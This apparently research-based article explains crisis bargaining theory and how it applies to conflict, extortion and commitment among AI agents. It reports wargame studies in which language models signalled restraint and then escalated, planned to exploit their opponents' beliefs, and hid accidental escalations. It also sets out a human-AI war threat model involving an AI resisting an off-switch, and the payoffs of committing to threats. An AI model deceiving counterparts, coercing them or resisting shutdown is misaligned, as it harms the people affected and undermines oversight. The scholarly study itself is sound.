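# Crisis bargaining theory and threats between AI systems

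## The bargaining model of war and its assumptions

Crisis bargaining theory, which draws on political science and game theory, models confrontations in which each side can harm the other as negotiations. Its central puzzle is why these negotiations ever end in fighting. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always some settlement that would have left both better off.

The theory developed during the Cold War as an account of bargaining between states. Since 2020, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) have applied it to AI agents that might one day bargain with, threaten and fight one another. CLR is a UK charity concerned with the risk that advanced AI causes suffering on an astronomical scale.

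### The power to hurt

The founding idea came from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that most conflicts are bargaining situations. What each side can get depends on what the other decides to do, and some outcomes are worse for both than others. A union, for example, does not want to ruin the employer, and it may do best by winning concessions without having to strike. Schelling regarded conflicts in which the two sides' interests are wholly opposed as a special case, found only in wars of extermination.

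In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. An army that uses brute force takes what it wants, and its success depends only on whether it is stronger than whatever stands in its way. Coercion works through the victim's choices. Causing pain gains nothing directly, but a person who expects pain and can avoid it by giving way may do so. Schelling wrote that "the power to hurt is bargaining power," and it works best when nobody has to use it.

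Coercion also requires that the victim know what the coercer wants and believe that compliance will bring safety, since someone who expects to die either way has no reason to comply. The coercer must care more about what the victim can do for it than about the victim's pain. Two parties who each wanted above all to see the other suffer would have nothing to bargain about and would just hurt each other.

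A threat is a declaration that one party will harm another, at some loss to itself, unless the other complies with a demand. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, distinguished threats that deter from threats that compel. A deterrent threat is meant to keep an adversary from starting something. The threatener can lay a minefield, for example, and wait indefinitely, because the adversary has to make the first move. A compellent threat is meant to make an adversary act, so the threatener has to move first, set a deadline and make clear how much compliance is enough. Extortion is a threat of this second kind. Schelling illustrated the difference with a car blocking a road. Its driver only has to stay there. A driver who wants it gone has to reach a speed at which he can no longer stop, while the other driver still has time to pull away.

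Either sort of threat fails if nobody believes it. Credibility is the degree to which others have reason to believe that an agent will do what it says. It is hard to establish because carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener and, once the victim has refused, gains nothing. Schelling took an example from the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is, and the captive keeps quiet. The mate laughs because a man with his throat cut can't tell them anything, and the captive knows that the captain knows it. Threateners usually address this problem by making it impossible or very damaging to back down later, for instance by stretching a trip wire across the enemy's path or staking national honour on the response.

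### The bargaining range

If conflict is bargaining, then a war is a bargain that failed, and the failure needs explaining. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard statement of this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and his model is small enough to work through in full.

Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as a stretch of territory. Call A's share x, so that B's share is 1 − x, and suppose each state values its share at its size. If they fight, A wins the whole territory with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, both greater than zero. War is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B, on average.

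A prefers a settlement to war whenever x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers one whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, that is, whenever x is less than p + c_B. The bargaining range, the set of settlements that both prefer to war, is therefore every x between p − c_A and p + c_B. Its width is c_A + c_B, the combined cost of war to both sides, so the range is never empty as long as fighting costs anything.

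Suppose A would win with probability 0.6, and war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B. Any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 of the territory leaves both better off than fighting would.

In the model, a state's cost of war, c, is relative to the value it places on the prize. The same expected damage therefore gives a larger c to a state with less to gain from winning, and a state that cares enough about the territory can have a small c even if the war would be terrible. This will matter when the parties are AI systems whose values nobody knows for certain.

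Fearon's result refutes a common explanation of war, that both sides fight because both expect to gain. Suppose that A starts with only 0.3 of the territory, and that war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B. A would gain from war compared with the status quo. But if B handed over slightly more than 0.2 of the territory, A would have more than 0.5 and B would keep nearly half, so both would prefer this deal to war. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides don't make the deal. Fearon makes the same objection to explanations from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, because anarchy leaves states free to fight but doesn't explain why they would accept the losses that fighting brings.

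The result depends on three assumptions that Fearon considered fairly weak. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The states must be risk-neutral or risk-averse, meaning roughly that they like getting half the territory for certain at least as much as an even chance of getting all or none of it. And they must be able to divide the stakes finely enough that some division falls within the range. A larger simplification is that each state is a single rational actor that bears the costs of its own wars. Fearon set aside leaders who blunder and leaders who collect the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, although he considered the second case very important in practice.

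### Why the deal may fail

Fearon argues that private information can keep rational parties from reaching a settlement inside the range. Private information is what one party knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. Each side could in principle tell the other, but each has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows to get a better deal. A commitment problem can also prevent a settlement. This is a situation in which a deal that all parties prefer to fighting fails because someone would later gain by breaking it. For example, a rising power may be unable to bind itself not to exploit its future strength.

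Fearon's remaining explanation is indivisible stakes, though he had doubts about it. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and if there are only two possible outcomes, neither may fall inside the bargaining range. But states can usually add money or some other issue to the bargain. They can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts without a war. In the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War, the rival candidates could in principle have alternated, three years for one and one for the other. Nobody would have accepted this, but the obstacle was domestic politics rather than the nature of the throne.

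The political scientist Robert Powell went further, arguing in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that indivisible stakes are not a separate cause of war at all. Using the numbers above, suppose the territory has to go whole to one side, and A and B draw lots for it, with A's chance set at 0.6. A can expect 0.6 from the draw, against 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4, against 0.25. The lottery has the same odds as the war and none of the costs, so both sides prefer it even though the territory can't be divided.

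If A loses the draw, it has nothing, but war is still worth 0.5 to it, so it will fight unless something holds it to the result. B can foresee this and has little reason to take part. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration. Two firms with a contract dispute will choose an arbitrator over an expensive trial if their chances are about the same, but only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. The underlying problem is therefore how to make the loser honour the draw, not the nature of the thing in dispute.

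Powell's argument also makes the assumption about risk unnecessary. If A and B both seek risk, and each values a share of the territory at its square, then half the territory is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. A now needs a share of about 0.71 to match a war worth 0.5, but B will let A have no more than 0.5, so no division suits them both. Both would still accept the lottery, because it pays A 0.6 and B 0.4, as before. Powell is left with two explanations of war between rational parties, private information and commitment problems.

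### From states to AI agents

The model came into AI research with Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Clifton wants to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among transformative AI systems, meaning systems that bring about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The failures he has in mind are destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas in which individually rational choices lead to a long-lasting loss of value. He is concerned partly because failed bargaining may destroy more when the bargainers are more capable. The concern doesn't depend on AI systems having goals of their own, since people with powerful but narrow AI tools could fail in the same ways. CLR's *Research Overview* still describes the agenda as an influence on current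 priorities.

Clifton accepts Powell's correction, restating the lottery as a draw from a war simulator that both sides trust. He treats private information and the difficulty of commitment as the most plausible causes of war between rational agents. In later work he adds a cause that Fearon does not list, incompatible commitments, which arise when parties have made binding demands that cannot all be met.

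He also extends the model from war to extortion. A successful threat only moves resources from one party to another, as theft does, but carrying out a threat destroys resources, as war does. The victim suffers the harm, and the threatener uses up resources inflicting it and may face retaliation or legal action. In one of Clifton's examples, a victim who gives in loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the victim refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the victim loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Both would have done better if the victim had given in or if nobody had made a threat. This is the same inefficiency as in war, so one can again ask why the two sides didn't settle.

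According to Clifton, AI agents would differ from states in their ability to make credible commitments, to modify themselves or build successor agents, and to model other agents. These differences could help agents avoid war. An agent that can bind itself could honour a lottery it has lost, perhaps by handing over to a successor whose goal is to keep the treaty. Agents that can examine one another closely might agree on who would win a war and so have no need to fight it. But an agent could also use its ability to bind itself to commit to carrying out threats. Clifton lists among the possible downsides of his own research programme that a better understanding of credible commitment might make compellent threats more effective and more common.

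He is also cautious about the word "rational". A system with humans in the loop, or a black-box agent produced by an evolution-like training process, may follow a tangle of rules of thumb that no utility function describes well.

### Agents that do not mind fighting

The model depends on c_A and c_B being positive. That assumption seems safe enough for states, but an AI agent gets its preferences from training, which might produce an agent that counts the other side's losses as gains.

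Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This includes vengefulness and hostility towards a particular group, but not punishment meant purely to deter future offenders. A spiteful agent values victory more. It also loses less from war, because the damage to its enemy makes up for some of the damage to itself.

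Fearon's model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that A values its own share as before but subtracts s times whatever B ends up with. A settlement is then worth x − s(1 − x) to A, and war is worth p − c_A − s(1 − p − c_B). Setting the two equal gives the smallest share that A will accept:

p − (c_A − s·c_B)/(1 + s)

With s at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, A's minimum rises from 0.50 to about 0.58. If B is also spiteful, the most B will concede falls in the same way.

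| Weight s on the other side's losses | Range if only A is spiteful | Range if both are spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 to 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.625 to 0.75 | closes at 0.625 |

When only one side is spiteful, the bargaining range shrinks as s grows but never closes, because B can always get A to settle by offering a bigger share. When both are spiteful, the range closes at s = 1, where each side minds the other's gain exactly as much as it values its own. This is Schelling's case of absolutely opposed interests, which leaves no room for coercion or a deal.

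Clifton's essay on artificial general intelligence, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, describes two kinds of agent that would lose nothing by fighting. A purely spiteful agent acts as though its only aim were to minimise another's utility. An unforgiving agent that does not get its preferred settlement would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept a different one. Clifton judges both to be "prima facie quite unlikely". This is a first impression that he doesn't argue for, but it seems reasonable, since both are extremes on a scale. He is more concerned with the less extreme cases, which he calls conflict-prone preferences. These narrow the bargaining range without eliminating it.

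Macé and colleagues describe several routes by which training might put an agent on that scale. The most direct is competition. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest relative to the others, an agent can get ahead by lowering its rivals' scores, so a preference for harming them becomes a good proxy for what training rewards. Spite could also help an agent as a commitment device. In the table, a B that knows A is spiteful has to offer at least 0.58 instead of 0.50. This works only if others can observe the preference, or at least believe it exists. An agent might also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate even when it does them no good. Finally, a tendency that is harmless in training might generalise badly. If the agents all cooperate because each would punish defection without limit, the punishment never happens and training doesn't correct its harshness.

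Developers could address these routes to spite by selecting agents on absolute performance, replacing zero-sum games in the training mix with other tasks that teach the same skills, and filtering vindictive examples out of human data. However, if spite gets A a better deal, making well-behaved AIs less spiteful could make them easier to exploit. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because rivals will often not know how spiteful an agent is or will already have fixed their own policy. The more serious doubt is whether the changes would last. The researchers think such measures would matter most where developers have otherwise failed to give an AI the goals they intended, and they are not confident that anyone could still shape its spitefulness in that case.

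Evidence on actual systems is thin. In a game of allocating points, *neuralFOMO* (2025) found clear differences among eight language models. Llama-4-Maverick had the most envious profile, scoring high both for self-interest and for reducing its peer's points. Claude-3.7-Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 made the same choice in every turn, while GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash adapted to their opponent. The developers have all released newer models since, and the tested models were competing for points rather than territory. The results show that the trait varies between models, but not what s would be if something were at stake. CLR is working on how to measure such traits. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposes identifying the properties that make AI systems more prone to catastrophic conflict and testing current systems for them, and CLR's present work on language models covers sadism and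 punitiveness as well as spite.

A liking for risk also makes conflict more likely. Each of the two gamblers above wanted a larger share before it would give up its chance of winning everything. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that AI companies consider making their systems averse to risk in resources, so that even an AI with the wrong goals would prefer being paid to cooperate to gambling on rebellion. The proposal wouldn't work on an AI strong enough to be nearly certain of winning, because rebellion would carry little risk for it.

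Moderate spite can lead to war even when both sides still prefer some peaceful settlement to fighting. In the example, a B with no spite will accept A's demand for 0.70 of the territory, but a B with spite s = 0.5 would rather fight. A may be unable to tell which B it faces.

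## Private information and the incentive to misrepresent it

Besides not knowing how spiteful B is, A may underestimate how much B values the territory or how well B can withstand the damage.

### The risky demand

Suppose again that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and lose 0.1 by fighting. B's cost of fighting is 0.05 with probability q and 0.35 otherwise, and only B knows which. War is worth 0.35 to a low-cost B and 0.05 to a high-cost B, so a low-cost B will let A have up to 0.65 of the territory and a high-cost B up to 0.95.

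If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, only those two figures are worth considering. Demanding 0.65 gets A 0.65 for certain. Demanding 0.95 gets A 0.95 if B's cost is high and a war worth 0.5 if it is low, which on average comes to

0.95(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.95 − 0.45q

This is more than 0.65 whenever q is below 2/3. At q = 0.3, the risky demand is worth 0.815 to A and leads to war 30% of the time.

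A is acting rationally when it risks war, even though it knows that a division at 0.65 would suit both sides whichever B it faces. It gains 0.30 if B gives in and loses only 0.15 if B fights. The chance of war rises with q until q reaches 2/3, where A switches to the safe demand and the chance drops to zero. War is therefore most likely when q is just below 2/3, where A thinks that B will probably fight but isn't sure enough to make the safe demand.

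B could tell A that it has a low cost. If A believed this, it would demand only 0.65 and there would be no war. But a high-cost B would then say the same thing, since it would keep 0.35 of the territory instead of 0.05. Because both types would make the same claim, A learns nothing from it.

### What a guaranteed peace requires

A different bargaining procedure, such as one with more rounds of offers or a mediator, might do better. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, study all such procedures at once, assuming only that either side can reject a settlement and fight. They use the revelation principle, a result from economics. For any procedure, there is another that produces the same outcomes and in which each side simply reports its private information and has no reason to lie. If no procedure of this kind can guarantee peace, then no procedure can.

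A procedure that always ends in peace has to give a high-cost B and a low-cost B the same settlement on average. If the low-cost B got more, the high-cost B would imitate it, since doing so would carry no risk of war. A state can therefore get a better settlement by being more resolved only where there is some chance of war.

When the uncertainty is only about costs, an arbitrator could settle the dispute peacefully by proposing 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which matches their chances of winning. Both would prefer this to fighting, whatever their costs. In the example, any fixed division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.65 would work. But A has no reason to go to the arbitrator, because at q = 0.3 it expects 0.815 from making its own demand.

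Uncertainty about strength is harder to overcome. Here too a peaceful procedure must give every type of a state the same settlement on average, so it must give all of them enough to satisfy the strongest. Suppose that the strongest possible A expects to win with probability 0.7, averaging over the opponents it might face, and that the strongest possible B expects the same. Both can reasonably believe this, because neither knows how strong the other is. The strongest A will fight rather than take less than 0.7 − c_A, and the strongest B will fight rather than take less than 0.7 − c_B. There is enough territory for both only if

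(0.7 − c_A) + (0.7 − c_B) ≤ 1

The two costs must therefore add up to at least 0.4, or 0.2 each if they are equal. The costs in the first example of the bargaining range, 0.1 and 0.15, add up to only 0.25. With those costs, no procedure could guarantee peace, even though everyone would know that some settlement was better for both sides than war. An outside power could make up the difference by adding 0.15 to what the two sides have to share.

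Fey and Ramsay's condition doesn't determine how likely war is. Below the threshold, war is possible but could be unlikely. Above it, a peaceful procedure exists, but the two sides may not be using it.

### Proof instead of talk

We have assumed so far that B cannot prove what it knows. AI agents might be able to, since they could in principle let others inspect their code. Under some conditions, the ability to prove private information is enough to make agents reveal all of it.

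Suppose B can prove how strong it is, and A knows that it can. The strongest B will do so to get better terms. A will then assume that a silent B is not the strongest, which gives the next strongest a reason to prove its strength too. This continues down to the weakest B, which has nothing to gain from proving its strength but reveals its weakness by staying silent. Economists call this unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. After unraveling, A knows how strong B is and can make a demand that B will accept.

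Unraveling can fail if proving one's strength also exposes something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country with a weak point in one of two places. Its rival could make a sneak attack on either, but would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, so it doesn't attack while it has to guess. Inspectors who came to measure the country's army would also find the weak point. If the country is strong and lets them in, it will get acceptable terms but then suffer the attack, so it does better to keep them out and fight.

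The same thing would happen to the low-cost B above. Proving its cost would get it an offer of 0.35, exactly what war is worth to it, so any loss from being inspected would make silence the better choice.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the problem disappears if the country can prove its strength without revealing the weak point. This may be difficult for an AI agent. If its evidence is its source code or all the parameters of a neural network, it may have no clean way to show one part and hide the rest.

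### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose letting an agent disclose its private information only to a counterpart that has committed to using it in an agreed way. Each agent submits a commitment device that determines whom it discloses its information to and what it does afterwards. Both can depend on the devices that the other agents have submitted. In the war example, the country's device would reveal its strength and its weak point only if the rival's device committed the rival to offering a share equal to the country's true chance of winning and to leaving the weak point alone. If the rival submitted any other device, it would learn nothing and the country would fall back on punishing it.

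The two researchers prove that agents with such devices can reach a wide range of outcomes in equilibrium, meaning that none of them would gain by switching to another device on its own. An outcome qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- It is feasible. Some joint plan, which may include a lottery, would produce it.
- It gives each agent, whatever that agent's private information, at least what it could expect to secure if the others did their worst to it while keeping their own secrets.

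A settlement that every type of each country prefers to war meets both conditions, so private information need never cause these agents to fight. Fey and Ramsay's result does not apply to them because a weak country can no longer imitate a strong one. The weak country would still like the strong country's terms, but the rival's device grants them only to a country that proves it is strong.

The theorem therefore depends heavily on agents being able to prove what they disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that nobody can fake a disclosure, that commitments bind, and that the agents share a source of random numbers they all trust. They also assume that the agents start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is. Even then, the theorem shows only that a good equilibrium exists. There are many other equilibria, some of them wasteful, and agents aiming at different ones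 could still end up in conflict.

A further weakness is that the devices in the theorem cooperate only with specific devices fixed in advance, so they would be poorly suited to dealing with an agent that another developer had built. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also wrote a program that takes the other agent's program as input and runs it to check whether it would disclose its information and keep its side of the bargain. If so, their program does the same.

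The other program may also be simulating this one, so the two could simulate each other forever. To prevent this, at each level of simulation the program has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking. A shared random signal makes copies of the program do this at the same moment. Because the program sometimes doesn't check, a program that cheats will occasionally go unpunished. Its expected gain is at most the highest payoff in the game multiplied by (1 − ε)⁻² − 1, which is about 2% of that payoff when ε is 0.01.

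Using such programs in practice would raise two problems. An agent has to show that the code it hands over governs its behaviour, and the code may reveal the agent's secrets before the other side has committed to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other in full and report only what the devices allow. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything more. DiGiovanni and Clifton present this as an ideal to work towards, and state that neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough for it.

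Clifton doubts that even much more advanced agents would necessarily become transparent to one another. Building a more transparent successor takes time, and an agent that stops to build one may fall behind rivals that don't. Early systems might also become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect one another or redesign themselves. Developers could perhaps ease both problems by building the tools for disclosure before agents need them. Clifton also worries about computational limits, which would remain however early developers started. The only way to find out how willing a very complex agent is to fight might be to simulate it in many hypothetical situations, which would take a lot of computation. He also warns that partial progress on disclosure and commitment could make things worse, even if perfecting both would solve the problem.

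### Signals in a simulated nuclear crisis

Without such tools, an AI agent can offer only its statements and its past behavior. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how language models use both in a simulated nuclear crisis. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

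On every turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. Each then publicly signaled what it would do and separately chose an action. The options formed a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each step a score between −95 and 1,000, which the models couldn't see, and counted an action as matching its signal if their scores were within 50 points.

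| Model | Action matched signal | Action exceeded signal | Action fell short of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's average combines very different behavior at low and high stakes. At the bottom of the escalation ladder, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500 points, where the options are mostly nuclear threats, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, and above 500 points 60% were. Payne interprets this as Claude building trust while the stakes were low and then exploiting it.

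However, the measure is lenient at the bottom of the ladder. All the conventional military options lie within 60 points of one another, so a model could announce large exercises (40), launch a full-scale assault (80) and still count as having kept its word. Some actions may also have exceeded what the model announced by accident, because the simulation sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one.

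GPT-5.2 misled its opponents mainly through its record of restraint. It seldom escalated in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of the eight, Gemini noted GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened and forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead ordered multiple nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had been inferring GPT-5.2's willingness to fight from its past behaviour, which poorly predicted what it would do when it was about to lose for good.

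The accidents also gave the models private information they could have disclosed. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of coming out one to three steps higher than the model had chosen. This happened on 46 turns, and only the model that had acted knew. The prompts invited the models to consider revealing these accidents, but none ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Payne suggests that they may have found ambiguity useful, and some of their private reasoning supports this. Gemini, for instance, planned to exploit the impression that it was more reckless than it was. Admitting an accident might not have helped much, since a model that had escalated on purpose could have said the same thing.

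Opponents seldom backed down after threats. They de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions and 27% of 285 explicit conditional threats. The first figure mixes threats with attacks, because "nuclear-level" covers everything from announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration to using them. It is also hard to tell whether 25% is low without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after other moves.

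The results also call for caution because there were only twenty-one games, and newer models have replaced all three that played. Payne gave one leader a cautious, image-conscious personality and the other an unpredictable one with a high tolerance for risk. These profiles may have made every game more warlike, but they probably don't explain the differences between the models, which kept their distinctive styles whichever leader they played. The effect of deadlines is also hard to separate from the effect of the scenarios that had them. In one of those scenarios, the models read that whichever side hesitated would face total annihilation.

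*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) also found escalation, along with arms races, in all five of the older models tested. The cause is still disputed. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between two nuclear-armed AI players and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows. Language may be one influence, but Payne's design couldn't detect it because, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out, he ran every game in English.

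Payne hopes such simulations will become a tool for studying crises between states. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy without an auditable safety case, and that for now such games are best used to stress-test the models themselves. Payne's results seem better suited to stress-testing, particularly his finding that a model can look restrained until it faces a deadline.

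The wording of the scenarios matters most for his finding on preventive reasoning. In every game between a rising and a declining power, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted, which is the logic of preventive war. But the rising power's prompt described this as its moment, and the declining power's prompt included a warning that backing down would bring challenges around the world. In one game, Claude cited the scenario as stating that the opportunity might not come again.

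The rules may also explain why no model ever chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved giving ground, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took, 6.9% of the total, was to return their forces to where they had started. Payne finds this alarming and wonders whether training has left the models unable to capitulate. But territory went to whichever side escalated further, and one side's gain was always the other's loss, so a model could only lose ground by conceding. A model could propose a ceasefire, but the rules didn't let the two sides make one binding. A game ended only when one side won or surrendered, when both launched all-out nuclear war, or when time ran out. The simulation therefore can't show whether the models would have accepted a settlement that both preferred to fighting, or whether they would have kept to it.

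## Commitments to keep a deal and commitments to carry out a threat

Two sides can know a great deal about each other and still fight. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war each side usually understands the other's strength and resolve, yet many such wars last a decade. He also notes that Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler, because it concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Private information explains neither case well, but a commitment problem could, because it can cause war even when neither side has private information.

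### Preventive war

Suppose A and B have a prize worth 1 to divide today and another worth 1 to divide tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner takes both prizes, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A would win a war today with probability 0.7, but its chance will fall to 0.3 by tomorrow. Both sides know all of this.

Fighting today is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to A and 0.5 to B. Both would do better with a split that gave A 1.4 and B 0.6. But today's prize is only 1, so B would have to give A the other 0.4 tomorrow, when A will be weak. A war tomorrow would be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to A, so B could offer 0.2 and A would take it. Peace therefore gives A at most 1 today and 0.2 tomorrow, a total of 1.2, which is less than 1.3, so A attacks today. B would hand over all of today's prize to prevent the attack and promise more tomorrow, but A has no reason to believe the promise.

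This assumes that B sets the terms tomorrow. If A could make the final offer instead, it could get 0.4, since war would be worth only 0.6 to B, and A would then prefer peace. But if A's chance of winning fell more steeply, to below 0.2 tomorrow, A would attack today no matter who made the offers.

Powell shows that a similar mechanism can also produce pre-emptive attacks, where whoever strikes first gains an advantage, and wars over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights. Conceding a source of power weakens the side that concedes it and invites further demands. In all these cases, bargaining breaks down when power shifts within a single period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In Powell's model with endless rounds of bargaining, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, a sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of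 winning is enough to cause war, provided the states care enough about the future.

Laboratory experiments with human subjects support the emphasis on commitment. People fought much more often when there was a commitment problem, whereas private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high costs of fighting almost eliminated preventive wars when the rising side's first offer was large enough. High costs have a similar effect in the example above, but even if B gives up all of today's prize, A prefers peace only once war costs each side more than 0.4. The threshold is this high because raising the costs makes war less attractive to A today but also lets B offer less tomorrow.

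### Humanity as the declining power

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this argument to a conflict between humans and AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals opposed to ours. Humanity is in A's position. It may be able to win now, but it expects the AIs to grow stronger and cannot rely on them to honour today's bargain when they do. Humanity might attack to stop their rise, or the AIs might expect this and attack first.

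Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such a shift in power. AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, some of their abilities appear suddenly, and they may come to improve themselves. He is most concerned about sudden jumps, because Fearon has argued that rational parties may be able to manage a gradual shift by bargaining.

Some of the most obvious deals would themselves shift power. An AI would become weaker by accepting an off-switch and stronger by winning the right to improve itself, so either concession would change the terms of the next bargain. Goldstein therefore doubts that the two sides could easily compromise on either.

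Goldstein's remedy is to cap improvements in AI capabilities. Humans still decide how much computing power to give their potential rival, which is a form of control that a declining state usually lacks. But a cap would work only if competing developers and governments could hold one another to it, which is another commitment problem. Goldstein's argument also excludes AIs that are vastly stronger than humanity, because they would lose so little by fighting that the bargaining model would no longer apply.

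### Programs that read each other

B cannot make a credible promise because it will be free to choose again tomorrow. A computer program could remove that freedom. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts.

His main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect in a single ordinary game. Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and the players earn 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither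 has a reason to switch.

Tennenholtz proves that players in many other games can use this method to agree on any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least the payoff the others could hold it to. They all submit the same program, which contains each player's part in the outcome and a punishment for anyone who submits a different program. In the preventive-war example, B's program could give A 1 today and 0.4 tomorrow, so A would not need to attack.

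Agreements that rely on exact copying are fragile, though, because two programs that behave identically but differ by one character would defect against each other. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) considers such agreements unlikely in practice and proposes a simple program that is more robust. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes another approach, a program that defects unless it can prove that its counterpart will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate if their limit on proof length is high enough. Transparency therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player facing a program that always defects gains nothing by submitting a more cooperative one.

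In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could play such games. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

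They then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other, rewriting them after reading the opponent's previous code. Agents instructed to deceive made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. This is encouraging, although the agents could hide their deception only in short Python programs, which are much easier to inspect than the neural network that wrote them.

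An agent would also have to prove that its program controls what it does. Clifton gives the example of two robots that play by pressing buttons. Each can see that the other's code returns "cooperate", but this does not prove that the other robot will press the right button. Program games are also limited in Goldstein's conflict, because one side is human and has no source code to submit.

### What commitment does for a threatener

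An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can probably also bind itself to carry out a threat. Clifton's extortion example has the following payoffs:

| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Target gives in | −5 | 5 |
| Target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat | −10 | −2 |

If the threatener cannot commit to carrying out its threat, the threat is not credible, like that of Schelling's pirate captain. The target refuses because it knows the threatener would lose 2 and gain nothing by carrying it out.

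Clifton notes some exceptions. A threatener that expects to make many threats may carry out the early ones to build a reputation. People also punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing, people typically reject splits they find unfair. AI systems might do the same if humans help make their decisions or if training gives them humanlike habits.

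Now suppose that the threatener can bind itself, and that the target gives in with probability r. Making the threat is worth

5r − 2(1 − r) = 7r − 2

to the threatener. This is positive whenever r is above 2/7, or about 29%, so threatening can pay even if most targets refuse. A target that is sure the threat is binding would save 5 by giving in. But some targets will doubt the threat, and others may already have bound themselves to refuse, so the threatener will end up carrying out some of its threats.

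Making threats more credible can therefore increase the combined loss before reducing it. When a threatener carries out a threat, the two sides lose 12 in total. If targets give in 25% of the time, threats aren't worthwhile, so nobody makes them and nothing is lost. If greater credibility raises the figure to 30%, threats become worthwhile and the two sides lose an average of 8.4 per threat. At 90%, their combined loss falls to 1.2, though the target still loses 5.5 on average because it usually gives the threatener what it demands.

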